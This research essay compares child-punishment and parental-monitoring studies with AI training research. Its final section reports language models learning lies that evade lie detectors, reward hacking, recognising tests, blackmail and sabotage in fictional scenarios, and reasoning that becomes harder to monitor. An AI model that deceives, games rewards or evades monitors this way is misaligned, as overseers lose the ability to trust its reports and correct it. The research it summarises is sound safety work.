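Researchers can also compare a child with himself, checking whether he does worse in the years when his parents hit him more. This removes the influence of everything about him that stays constant, including his genes and basic temperament. Cuartas used this method in a 2024 study that Heilmann and colleagues also cite as evidence of harm. Like change scores, though, the method can't by itself separate the effects of smacking from those of other problems that year.

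Heilmann and colleagues report that in a study of 88 countries, those with bans on corporal punishment had 31 per cent lower rates of physical fighting among young people. But these countries probably differ from the others in many ways that affect fighting, including how they treat violence between adults.

### A smack to keep a child in time-out

Randomised trials avoid these problems, and a few have tested spanking. In these trials, run in the United States in the 1980s, Mark Roberts and his colleagues treated very disobedient children, about four years old, by teaching their parents to use time-out on a chair. One method they tested for children who got off the chair was to give them two light smacks on the bottom and put them back.

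Gershoff included three of these trials among her five studies of immediate compliance, and their results look contradictory. Arthur Bean and Roberts found a very large advantage for spanking (d = 3.39, with 24 children). Dan Day and Roberts found none (d = −0.01, with 16 children). Roberts and Scott Powers found a slight disadvantage (d = −0.25, with 36 children).

The difference lies mainly in what the comparison children received. In the first trial, they either could leave the chair when they liked or had no time-out at all. In the second, a comparison child who left the chair spent about a minute in a small room with a barrier across the doorway, and this worked as well as spanking. In the third, the comparison children received one of three other methods, including the barrier, which again worked well. So spanking worked better than having no effective way to keep a child on the chair,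 but no better than the barrier. Gershoff's average of 1.13 combines these comparisons, so a parent can't use it to decide which alternative to use.

Supporters of occasional spanking rely heavily on these trials. Larzelere and Brett Kuhn published a meta-analysis in 2005 comparing spanking with other penalties. According to *Physical punishment of children by US parents*, they concluded that spanking may be effective when used conditionally, for example as an open-handed swat on the bottom of a child aged two to six after milder methods have failed. Ferguson reports that this conditional spanking did better than 10 of the 13 alternatives, including ignoring the child and taking away privileges. Severe corporal punishment did worse than the alternatives. In HealthDay's article, Larzelere says that children cooperate better with milder methods after such spanking, so parents need to spank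 less.

Gershoff's side can accept the trials' findings and still reject the advice. If a minute behind a barrier works as well as hitting, a parent who hits gains nothing and risks the hitting becoming more severe. Heilmann and colleagues cite a Canadian review in which 75 per cent of physical abuse cases began as physical punishment. That figure doesn't show how often physical punishment leads to abuse. The rate must be much lower, given how many parents use physical punishment. Larzelere's side can reply that some families have no suitable room, and that a frantic four-year-old may find being shut in worse than a smack.

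The evidence that the two methods work equally well is weak. With eight children in each group, the second trial's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1, so either method could have been much better than the other.

The trials also tested spanking on the easiest possible task, keeping a child on a chair while his mother watched. He was almost certain to be caught if he got off, and lying about it would have been useless. Day and Roberts counted a child as compliant if he began to obey his parent's instruction within five seconds. The trials can't show how he would behave when nobody was watching, such as when he was alone in the kitchen with a biscuit tin.

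### Does corporal punishment do any lasting good?

None of the five syntheses found a lasting benefit on average. This result is fairly strong because researchers on both sides had reason to look for a benefit, and a large one would have been hard to miss in so many children.

At least one study has found evidence that physical punishment improves behaviour in the long term, although Cuartas writes in BOLD that none has. Larzelere, Cox and Smith describe research by Marjorie Gunnoe and Carrie Mariner in which spanking predicted less aggression later among children aged four to seven, among African-American children and among girls, when the children themselves reported the aggression. It predicted more aggression among eight- to eleven-year-olds and among white children.

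Results for several subgroups from one study are weak evidence, and the difference by race has not held up well. *Race as a Moderator of Associations Between Spanking and Child Outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016) combined five studies of 11,814 white and 3,065 black American children and found that spanking was linked to harmful outcomes about equally strongly in both groups.

The remaining support for spanking is short-term obedience under close supervision, and a few small trials in which another method worked as well. The evidence on internalisation is mostly unfavourable, but it is correlational and much of it is more than 40 years old. Three old studies of 309 people give no clear answer on whether spanking makes children obey a rule when nobody is watching, so parents have almost no evidence that it does.

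### Does it do harm, and how much?

Corporal punishment probably does some harm on average. The matched samples and the differences between identical twins both suggest this, and they have different weaknesses, so it would be something of a coincidence if other causes explained both. But the psychotherapy result shows that the usual adjustments can make a helpful or harmless response look damaging. So I think Ferguson's 0.07 is nearer the top than the middle of the plausible range for ordinary spanking's effect on later behaviour problems, with zero still possible.

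If half of all children were spanked and half had more behaviour problems than the typical child, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that 53.5 per cent of the spanked children were in the worse-behaved half, compared with 46.5 per cent of the others. No parent could notice this difference in one child. The gap is 0.14 standard deviations, not much smaller than the 0.20 that home visits achieved in the British trial of coaching for parents. If a programme with an effect of 0.20 is worth paying for, it seems odd to call a harm of 0.14 trivial when so many children are exposed to it.

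The true figure could be larger than the estimate because spanking is poorly measured. Researchers usually rely on parents' memories of how often they hit a child. If only half the variation in those reports reflected real differences in spanking, a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as 0.07. Errors in measuring earlier behaviour inflate the estimate instead, because researchers then adjust for only part of the difference between difficult and easy children.

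The average also covers very different practices. In Ferguson's data, the adjusted correlation for spanking was 0.06 and not significant for children under seven, and 0.12 for those aged 7 to 11. He had only three studies of the older group, so the contrast is tentative, but it fits the critics' view that a swat at age three differs from one at age ten. Severe and frequent hitting is more clearly harmful, and even Larzelere and Kuhn found that it had worse outcomes than other penalties. Heilmann and colleagues' statement that physical punishment is "universally harmful" goes further than the evidence on rare, mild smacks supports.

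Their argument for a ban doesn't depend entirely on these numbers. They also say that children should have the same legal protection from assault as adults, and the law doesn't require evidence of lasting harm to forbid a man to slap his wife. Someone could accept that argument while believing that the average smack has no lasting effect.

This large body of research provides very little evidence on whether hitting makes children more secretive. The studies of lying in Singapore and West Africa are more relevant, despite their weaknesses, because they examined deception.

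## How parents come to know what teenagers do

Teenagers spend much of their time out of their parents' sight, so parents can respond only to what they find out. By the 1990s, many psychologists had reported that teenagers committed fewer offences if their parents monitored them, that is, kept track of where they went, whom they met and what they did. In *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall (2024) recall television advertisements in which parents said that their children didn't smoke, and that they knew this because they asked.

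In most of the studies behind this advice, researchers asked teenagers how much their parents really knew about their activities and treated a high score as a sign of monitoring. They didn't record anything the parents did. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that parents can get their knowledge in other ways. A father may know where his son was on Saturday because he questioned him, or because the boy came home and talked about it. If most of the knowledge comes from teenagers who talk, the studies had shown only that open teenagers offend less, and parents might gain nothing by questioning their children harder.

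### Telling, asking and rules

Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured what parents knew and, separately, three possible sources of that knowledge. Disclosure means a child tells parents, unasked, about activities away from them. Solicitation means parents ask, for instance about the day at school. Control, in this research, means rules that require a child to inform parents or get permission, for example to stay out late on a weekday.

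Parents' knowledge came mainly from teenagers' disclosure, which also had the closest link with delinquency, whether Stattin and Kerr looked at general rule-breaking or contact with the police. Their companion paper of the same year, *What parents know, how they know it, and several forms of adolescent adjustment*, supported this with a second Swedish sample and more measures of how well teenagers were doing. Brown and Bakken (2010) report that psychologists found it odd that teenagers whose parents asked more questions and exerted more control tended to be doing worse.

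Parents may still have a good deal of influence over how much teenagers tell them, because a teenager may talk freely only to a parent who has listened well for years.

*Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent*, a summary of the Swedish research, reports that teenagers who felt controlled were doing worse. Parents' control, including rules, was associated with good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for that feeling. Suppose stricter rules lower delinquency by 0.15 standard deviations but raise the feeling of being controlled by 0.5, and each unit of that feeling raises delinquency by 0.3. The feeling then adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to delinquency, which cancels the benefit. A researcher who compared only rules and delinquency would see no connection.

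Rules could also appear to help in such an analysis even if they had no effect. A boy who keeps breaking his curfew clashes with it more often than an obedient boy with the same curfew, so he feels more controlled. Among boys who feel equally controlled, those with stricter parents would then tend to be more obedient.

Both Swedish samples were surveyed only once. *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (Kerr, Stattin and Burk, 2010) followed teenagers over time and found that their disclosure predicted what parents knew later, while parents' questions and rules did not. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog, 2019) reports that the 2010 study also found that teenagers who told their parents more were less delinquent later, and that more delinquent teenagers later told their parents less. More asking predicted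 more delinquency, perhaps because worried parents ask more questions.

### What happens after a teenager tells

In *Open up or close down* (2010), Lauree Tilton-Weaver and colleagues found that when parents reacted coldly or angrily to what teenagers told them, the teenagers later disclosed less and kept more secrets. These reactions also made teenagers, especially older ones, feel more controlled.

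Of all the research on families, studies of how parents come to know what teenagers do bear most directly on whether punishment teaches children to hide. A parent who punishes what a child reveals is also punishing the telling, which happened more recently than the misbehaviour. Suppose a girl drinks at a party on Friday and tells her mother on Sunday, and her mother shouts at her for an hour. By the reasoning behind the buzzer experiments, the girl should come to feel uneasy about what she was doing just before the shouting, which was talking to her mother. She can avoid that unease next time by not telling her mother, even if she keeps going to parties.

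In the economic model, the penalty discourages disclosure. If the penalty is c = 4 and the girl has a one-in-ten chance of being found out when she keeps quiet (q = 0.1), telling raises her expected penalty by 3.6, from 0.4 to 4, as confessing did for the boy with the biscuits. If she gains only b = 1 from telling, in help or sympathy, she keeps quiet.

Her mother could keep the penalty of 4 for what she discovers herself but reduce it to r for anything the girl tells her. The girl then tells if r is less than b + qc, which is 1.4. A girl who hides her drinking already expects to lose only 0.4. If she tells and pays a penalty of 1.4, her net loss is also 0.4, so the reduced penalty deters drinking just as much, and her mother learns about the party.

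The discount makes less sense if the mother finds out about eight parties in ten. The girl would then tell even at the full penalty, because b + qc is 4.2, and a lower penalty would only make drinking cheaper. So leniency towards honesty is most useful when parents rarely find things out for themselves, as is usual with teenagers. (Engineers who train language models to report their own faults have a similar discount to set.)

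Nobody assigned parents at random to react calmly or angrily, so the evidence doesn't establish that angry reactions cause teenagers to hide more. A boy who admits to shoplifting probably gets an angrier reaction than one who admits to a late night, and he may well have more to hide the following year too. A teenager who gets on badly with his parents may also remember their reactions as colder than they were. Victoria Talwar did choose at random which young children to promise that they wouldn't get in trouble. The promise made them more likely to confess to peeking, but only when combined with an appeal for honesty.

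### Teenagers with nothing to hide

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that only one question in Stattin and Kerr's measure of disclosure was about willingness to tell, so a teenager could score well by answering when asked. Stattin and Kerr may therefore have attributed to disclosure some of what parents learned by asking.

The measure also mixed telling with hiding. Researchers now often separate them. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, for example, uses three questions about telling parents things and two about keeping secrets from them. A teenager can say little about her evenings without having any secrets, or chat about school every day and never mention that she shoplifts. If only secrecy is linked to delinquency, getting children to chat more may do little to reduce delinquency.

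Asking seems to work better in some other samples. In 2004, Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and Meeshay Williams-Wheeler reanalysed data on American high-school students, adding a measure of how hard the students thought their parents tried to know about their lives, according to Brown and Bakken. *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* (Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents' efforts to know predicted how much they knew, with a coefficient of 0.31 among 3,998 students. But Fletcher and her colleagues measured both at the same time, and a student whose mother knows a lot may assume that she tries hard.

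*Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge, feelings of being overly controlled* (Kapetanovic, Bohlin and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,520 Swedish teenagers and found that parents who set more rules knew more about what their teenagers did. Teenagers whose parents asked more questions engaged in more risky behaviour, apparently because the questions made them feel overcontrolled.

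A more basic objection is that parents may know least about the most delinquent teenagers simply because those teenagers have the most to hide, a possibility raised by Lahey, Van Hulle and colleagues (2008). Suppose every teenager tells his parents about 90 per cent of his innocent evenings and 20 per cent of his forbidden ones. A boy who breaks a rule on one evening in ten tells them about 83 per cent of his evenings, while a boy who breaks a rule on five evenings in ten tells them about 55 per cent. The two are equally candid about the same kind of evening, but the worse-behaved boy discloses less overall, so his parents know less. In this example, lower disclosure would predict delinquency even though disclosure does nothing to prevent it.

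Temperament could also produce the link, since an impulsive teenager may be more likely both to steal and to quarrel with his parents. In an ethnically diverse American sample, disclosure generally stopped predicting delinquency once researchers adjusted for personality.

### Comparing a family with itself

Researchers can control for lasting differences such as temperament by comparing each family with its own past, as Jorge Cuartas compared children with themselves in his study of physical punishment. They can then test whether a boy who tells his parents more than usual one year is less delinquent than usual the next.

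Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 1,515 teenagers from four Swedish towns and cities, who filled in questionnaires at about 13, 14 and 15½. Their statistical model separates each family's usual levels of disclosure, asking, rules and delinquency from rises and falls around those levels. The table gives standardised coefficients for ages 13 to 14, then 14 to 15½.

| Rise above the family's usual level | Outcome a year or so later | Coefficients |
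|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Delinquency | −0.18, −0.16 |
| Delinquency | Disclosure | −0.06, −0.10 |
| Rules | Delinquency | −0.06, −0.06 |
| Rules | Disclosure | +0.01, +0.01 (not significant) |
| Asking | Delinquency | +0.01, +0.01 (not significant) |
| Asking | Disclosure | +0.17, +0.16 |
| Disclosure | Asking | +0.13, +0.11 |

The objection that well-behaved teenagers tell their parents more because they have nothing to hide has some support, since teenagers who became more delinquent went on to tell their parents less. But teenagers who told their parents less also tended to become more delinquent later, and this link was rather stronger. It is the best reason in the Swedish data to think that telling parents things does some good, perhaps because parents who hear about trouble early can help.

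When parents asked more questions, teenagers later told them more, which counts against the idea that questions make teenagers say less. But the questions were fairly gentle. One item measured how often parents started a conversation about an ordinary day at school, and a teenager might respond differently to being interrogated about a missing bottle of vodka.

Rules had a very small effect on delinquency, if any. The researchers tested 12 such links, and this one was barely statistically significant. Rules did not predict any change in what teenagers told their parents.

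Another change in a boy's life, such as new friends, could still explain the link between disclosure and later delinquency. He might make older friends at 13, immediately stop telling his parents about his evenings, and start stealing a year later.

The study also had little delinquency to predict. The teenagers who stayed to the end had averaged 1.03 at age 13 on a delinquency scale from 1 to 3. Because the scale had seven questions, at least 79 per cent of them had reported no offence, so the results depend on a small minority. A third of the teenagers missed the last questionnaire, and those who left had been slightly more delinquent and less open at the start.

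Loes Keijsers had earlier made a similar comparison with 309 Dutch teenagers and found that disclosure didn't predict later delinquency within families. The two results may not conflict, because judging by the margins of error in the larger study, a sample of 309 would miss an effect the size of the one found there about half the time.

Other Swedish findings broadly agree with the table. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, published in December 2025, summarises research in which teenagers' disclosure to parents protected against risky behaviour and parents' rules helped prevent crime. Parents' questions had no such benefit, and could make things worse for teenagers who were adventurous or on poor terms with their parents. Parents also often overestimated how much they knew and how much their children told them.

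Disapproving of a teenager's friends may not work any better. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a 2013 analysis of Swedish friendship networks in which teenagers in mid-adolescence were more likely to befriend a delinquent peer when their parents expressed disapproval. Among older teenagers, disapproval was associated with less influence from delinquent friends if the teenager was already fairly delinquent, and more influence otherwise.

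### Watching without finding out

Aks and colleagues accept that most of what parents know comes from disclosure, but they argue that monitoring can change behaviour even when parents learn nothing from it. Their example is a phone that shares its location with a parent who never opens the app. The teenager may still stay away from certain places because the parent could look. In the economic model, the app raises the teenager's estimate of the chance of discovery, whatever the real chance is. He might then stop going to those places, or leave his phone at a friend's house when he goes.

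One review found only three studies that had tested how much of the link between monitoring and good behaviour runs through parents' knowledge, and it put the share at 6 to 34 per cent. The lowest figure seems to be a mistake, because the coefficients listed for it give 39 per cent under the review's own formula. The corrected range would be 8 to 39 per cent, so most of the link would still run through something other than parents' knowledge.

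But these percentages come from only five of the 16 tests. Aks and colleagues calculated no percentage where knowledge and the rest of monitoring's effect pointed in opposite directions. In Fletcher's data, among students whose parents knew equally much, those whose parents tried harder to know reported more substance use. Monitoring may therefore do something besides supplying knowledge, but that something isn't always good. (Or the parents who tried hardest had already smelled the smoke.)

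### Secrets teenagers think they may keep

Some secrets have nothing to do with misbehaviour, as when a girl won't tell her father which boy she likes. Judith Smetana and colleagues found that American parents and teenagers often disagree about which parts of a teenager's life parents should regulate, and that teenagers may resist questions about what they consider their own business. In an MDedge article, the psychologist Robert Laird says that children hide some things because they don't want their parents to know, and others because they don't think their parents should know.

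Teenagers told Marshall and Tilton-Weaver that avoiding punishment was one of several reasons behind what they did and didn't tell their parents. Some disclosed things when they thought their parents had a right to decide the matter, or when they wanted to be able to count on their parents' help. Some left out details they thought unnecessary, such as an ordinary evening with friends at a familiar place. Others kept quiet to escape control they didn't want.

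A rule about something a teenager sees as private gives her a reason to hide what she does without making her feel it is wrong. A mother might forbid her daughter to message a particular friend, and the daughter might carry on under a false contact name. In Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow's terms, the girl has understood the message and rejected it. A harsher penalty would make getting caught worse for her, but the rule would seem no fairer.

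In a 2009 experiment, Fumiko Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver had American teenagers read about imaginary parents who were moderately or highly controlling. The teenagers thought the highly controlling parents were intrusive and cared less about their child, especially when the control concerned personal matters. They judged strict rules and emotional pressure in much the same way. The experiment did not test what teenagers hide in response to control.

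A later study by the same researchers and others followed Swedish teenagers and found that rules predicted a fall in both rule-breaking and self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring predicted that teenagers would feel overcontrolled, which in turn predicted more rule-breaking. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (January 2026) makes a similar prediction based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own. On this theory, teenagers should tell more to parents who are involved in their lives without controlling them too much.

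Questions can still help when a teenager doubts that his parents have a right to ask. Laird and colleagues found in 2010 that mothers' questions predicted a drop in delinquency among young American teenagers who had a lot of unsupervised time, and among those who had little faith in their parents' authority. A parent who asks only when questions are welcome might therefore not question the teenagers who would benefit most.

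Some teenagers would like their parents to monitor them more. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* compared what 519 Americans aged 12 to 17 thought a good parent would do with what their own parents did. Depending on the subject, such as phones, health or money, 5.5 to 25.8 per cent thought their parents should monitor them more, and 8.5 to 23.8 per cent thought their parents should monitor them less. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less, and took more risks, than those who wanted no change. They may have told their parents less because their parents paid little attention.

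## Language models penalised for deception that is detected

With a language model, unlike with a family, researchers can set the penalty for lying and the chance of detection, then check every answer, including for lies that escaped the penalty.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one small piece at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the rule that sets these probabilities is called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions and a scoring system gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and those like the low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty is a low score, which need not cause pain or fear.

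Training favours whatever earns high scores, which may not be what the engineers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing program that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Similarly, if engineers penalise only the lies they detect, a model can score well either by telling the truth or by telling lies they miss.

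### A lie detector in the training process

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI tested which of these policies emerges. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one says all is well. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background information, regardless of what produced the answer.

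The researchers used 5 per cent of the examples to build a lie detector. As a language model processes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The detector uses the middle layer's numbers at the end of the answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be deceptive, without checking any facts.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Making a detector more sensitive raises both. In this study, a detector that flagged 1 in 1,000 honest answers caught about 68 per cent of lies, and one that flagged 1 in 100 caught about 91 per cent. Catching more than 99 per cent of lies meant flagging over 10 per cent of honest answers.

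Simulated workers then chose between the two answers in each pair. The cheap workers tended to prefer the lie, but whenever the detector flagged an answer, a more careful worker checked it. Cundy and Gleave represented these preferences with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

### Why truth should win above one third

If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie earns 2 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p. Its average reward is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. The truth always earns 1, so it pays better when 2 − 3p is less than 1, which means when p is greater than one third. (The model of the boy and the biscuits gives the same answer if he gains 1 by lying and pays 3 when caught.)

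The training used these rewards indirectly. The rewards set the odds of each worker's choice, and a second model learned from those choices to score new answers. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave say that a detected lie beat it about 5 per cent of the time, but their formula gives 12 per cent. With the 12 per cent figure, workers choose the truth more than half the time once p exceeds about 38 per cent, so the threshold hardly changes.

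All the detectors in the table below caught far more than a third of the lies. The first training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question and favours those that score best within the group. The second, DPO, trains the model only on the fixed pairs of answers.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Average reward of a lie, 2 − 3p | Deceptive answers after training |
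|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the first row, an average lie earned much less than the truth, yet the model ended up lying almost every time. The calculation went wrong because it treats p as fixed. The true positive rate applies only to the lies in Cundy and Gleave's collection, and a model in training can produce different ones. The first detector caught 57 of every 100 lies in the collection and missed 43. A policy that produced only lies like those 43 would earn 2 each time, twice as much as the truth.

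Training can produce such a policy even if the model does no planning. When one of the eight answers happens to be a lie that scores well, training makes similar answers more probable, and the next eight are likely to include more of them. The chance of detection falls as this process repeats. If it reached 5 per cent, a lie would score 1.85 on average.

### What kept some models honest

GRPO produced deception rates above 85 per cent when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. More accurate detectors led to mostly honest models. A detector that catches 95 per cent of lies misses only one in 20, and Cundy and Gleave think this gives the scoring model too few examples to learn which lies are rewarded. When they trained a scoring model on the exact rewards instead of the workers' choices, the detector had to be more accurate to keep the trained model honest.

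Penalising drift from the starting model, which seldom lied, also reduced deception when the penalty was large enough. GRPO subtracts this penalty from the reward, giving R − βD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the policy has drifted, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy of undetected lies has a reward of 2 and a drift of 8, while honesty has a reward of 1 and no drift. Honesty then scores 1 whatever the value of β, while lying scores 1.6 at β = 0.05 but only 0.4 at β = 0.2. In the experiment, with a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, roughly 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. Deception fell towards zero as β rose.

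DPO kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detection. It trains on fixed examples and never scores the model's own attempts, so the model has little chance to learn which lies are rewarded. But the original model already gave deceptive answers to 22 per cent of the questions, so some of the models trained with DPO were no more honest than the original. DPO mainly prevented the large rise in lying.

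False alarms may also make models more deceptive. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalised all the answers the detector flagged, including honest ones, without sending them to a careful worker. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80 to 90 per cent of lies, but deception rose again above 90 per cent, where false alarms were common. One run at 95 per cent was much more deceptive than the others, so the pattern may not be reliable.

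After training, Cundy and Gleave tested the models on new questions, with no penalty for lying. A model that lied in 8 per cent of its answers had therefore mostly stopped lying, at least on questions of this kind. They used another language model to judge the answers, and its judgements matched people's 91 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could change the results. The simulated workers were designed to prefer undetected lies, half the answers in the collection were lies, and the experiment didn't measure how useful the answers were. The main model had 8 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards, and its makers had already trained it to be honest. Tests on smaller versions showed no clear trend with size. Lie detectors work slightly better on larger models, but a larger scoring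 model may need fewer examples to learn which lies to reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show what level of detection would be safe for a leading company's model.

Cundy and Gleave compare their result with work at OpenAI by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who also found that penalising visible signs of cheating could make the cheating less visible without stopping it.

### Teaching a model the reasons for a rule

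Engineers can also train a model on rules and the reasons for them, instead of only penalising violations. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this approach to train models to reason about written rules against scheming (pursuing hidden aims) before acting. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, report that the effect of this training weakened only slightly after further training in other skills.

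The main caveat is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this a standing problem for tests of scheming and cites the OpenAI and Apollo study. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after a conversation whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3 per cent of tests, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

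*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compares training with and without reasons more directly. The tests used fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model avoided such behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the model's values and its reasons for avoiding the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

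The first set of examples was very similar to the test, so a high score might show only that a model had learned how to behave in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. This training set was much less like the test and about a twenty-eighth of the size of the largest set of temptations, but it improved behaviour on the test as much as that set did. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of conduct. Most of the benefit came from having a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, misconduct remained at 19 per cent.

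The rewritten answers were probably better in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving reasons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with much smaller models and found that a behaviour carried over to new situations better when the training included the reason for it.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with a model of 20 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming tests. One version received no reasons for the rules, one learned that they applied because its written principles said so, and one learned that they served American interests. The researchers then rewarded these versions for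 breaking the rules.

All three versions learned to break the rules. After 60 rounds of training that rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased in a certain way, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, compared with 60 per cent for the versions trained on rules. After 120 rounds, the rates were about the same. The versions trained on rules reasoned that the rules did not apply before giving 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model, so they hadn't simply forgotten the rules.

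The reasons made little difference. But damage to trust in American technology is an odd reason to avoid harmful answers, and explaining how those answers hurt people might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each version on its rules only once. Some of the good conduct survived training that rewarded cheating at programming. Afterwards, the versions with rules still cheated about half as often as the original model on a different kind of task.

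### Good conduct in some settings only

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. A model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites several studies which suggest that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. In one of them, which Anthropic published in November 2025, ordinary safety training improved the models' conduct in some settings but not in others.

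Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar gap in Claude 4. Nearly all its safety training consisted of conversations. This had been enough for models used mainly for chatting, but it did not carry over well to tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts. Engineers who tested such a model only in conversation would conclude that it had stopped misbehaving.

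### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" keeps the reward for the task unchanged and adds a second reward for honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the model first gives its answer and then writes a separate report on it, and that the reward for the report doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The reports missed little of the misbehaviour.

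Suppose a model earns 1 by cheating on a task and another 1 if the judge accepts its report as honest, and the judge catches 20 per cent of false reports. If admitting the cheating cancelled the task reward, a confession would earn 1 and a denial would earn 1.8 on average. With separate rewards, a confession earns 2 and a denial still earns 1.8. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned more than the truth, so training could favour lies that the detector missed. With separate rewards, even a false report that the judge always missed would earn no more than a true one.

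Separate rewards give engineers information but don't discourage the cheating, which earns as much as before. The engineers still have to change the task or the training.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which programming agents cheated because a test conflicted with their instructions. Two other models judged that the agent had recognised the conflict in its written reasoning in 97 per cent of the episodes. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models.

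Simply asking a model about its conduct works less well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given a description of a situation predicted their own behaviour poorly and understated how much harm they would do. Training may improve such reports. *Split Personality Training* also describes a study in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions went on to admit hidden aims under adversarial questioning.

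### What developers penalise

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can reveal cheating that is not visible in the answer, so developers monitor it but generally try not to reward or penalise it. In May 2026, OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research largely agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

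Redwood's remaining concern was that training might suppress rare statements. The faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned dangerous aims in 0.1 per cent of those, and the grader marked down only the episodes with such mentions, about 15 in every million episodes would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Training on that many episodes might stop the model from mentioning such aims without changing OpenAI's general measure. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3 per cent.

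Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning to the scoring system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier incidents. The policy of not scoring the reasoning therefore works only if the software carries it out correctly.

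Avoiding such accidents may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. TNW (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of confused reporting. The article gives no evidence that penalties caused the change.

Developers penalise cheating in finished work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a second model inspected programs that had passed their tests, and any it judged to be cheats received no reward. The developers also removed material that could reveal the solution and ran the tests in a separate environment, which made cheating harder. In *hacktrace* (2026), a detector penalised cheating during training, and afterwards about 1 per cent of answers to new programming tasks were cheats.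 There was no comparison model trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduced cheating.

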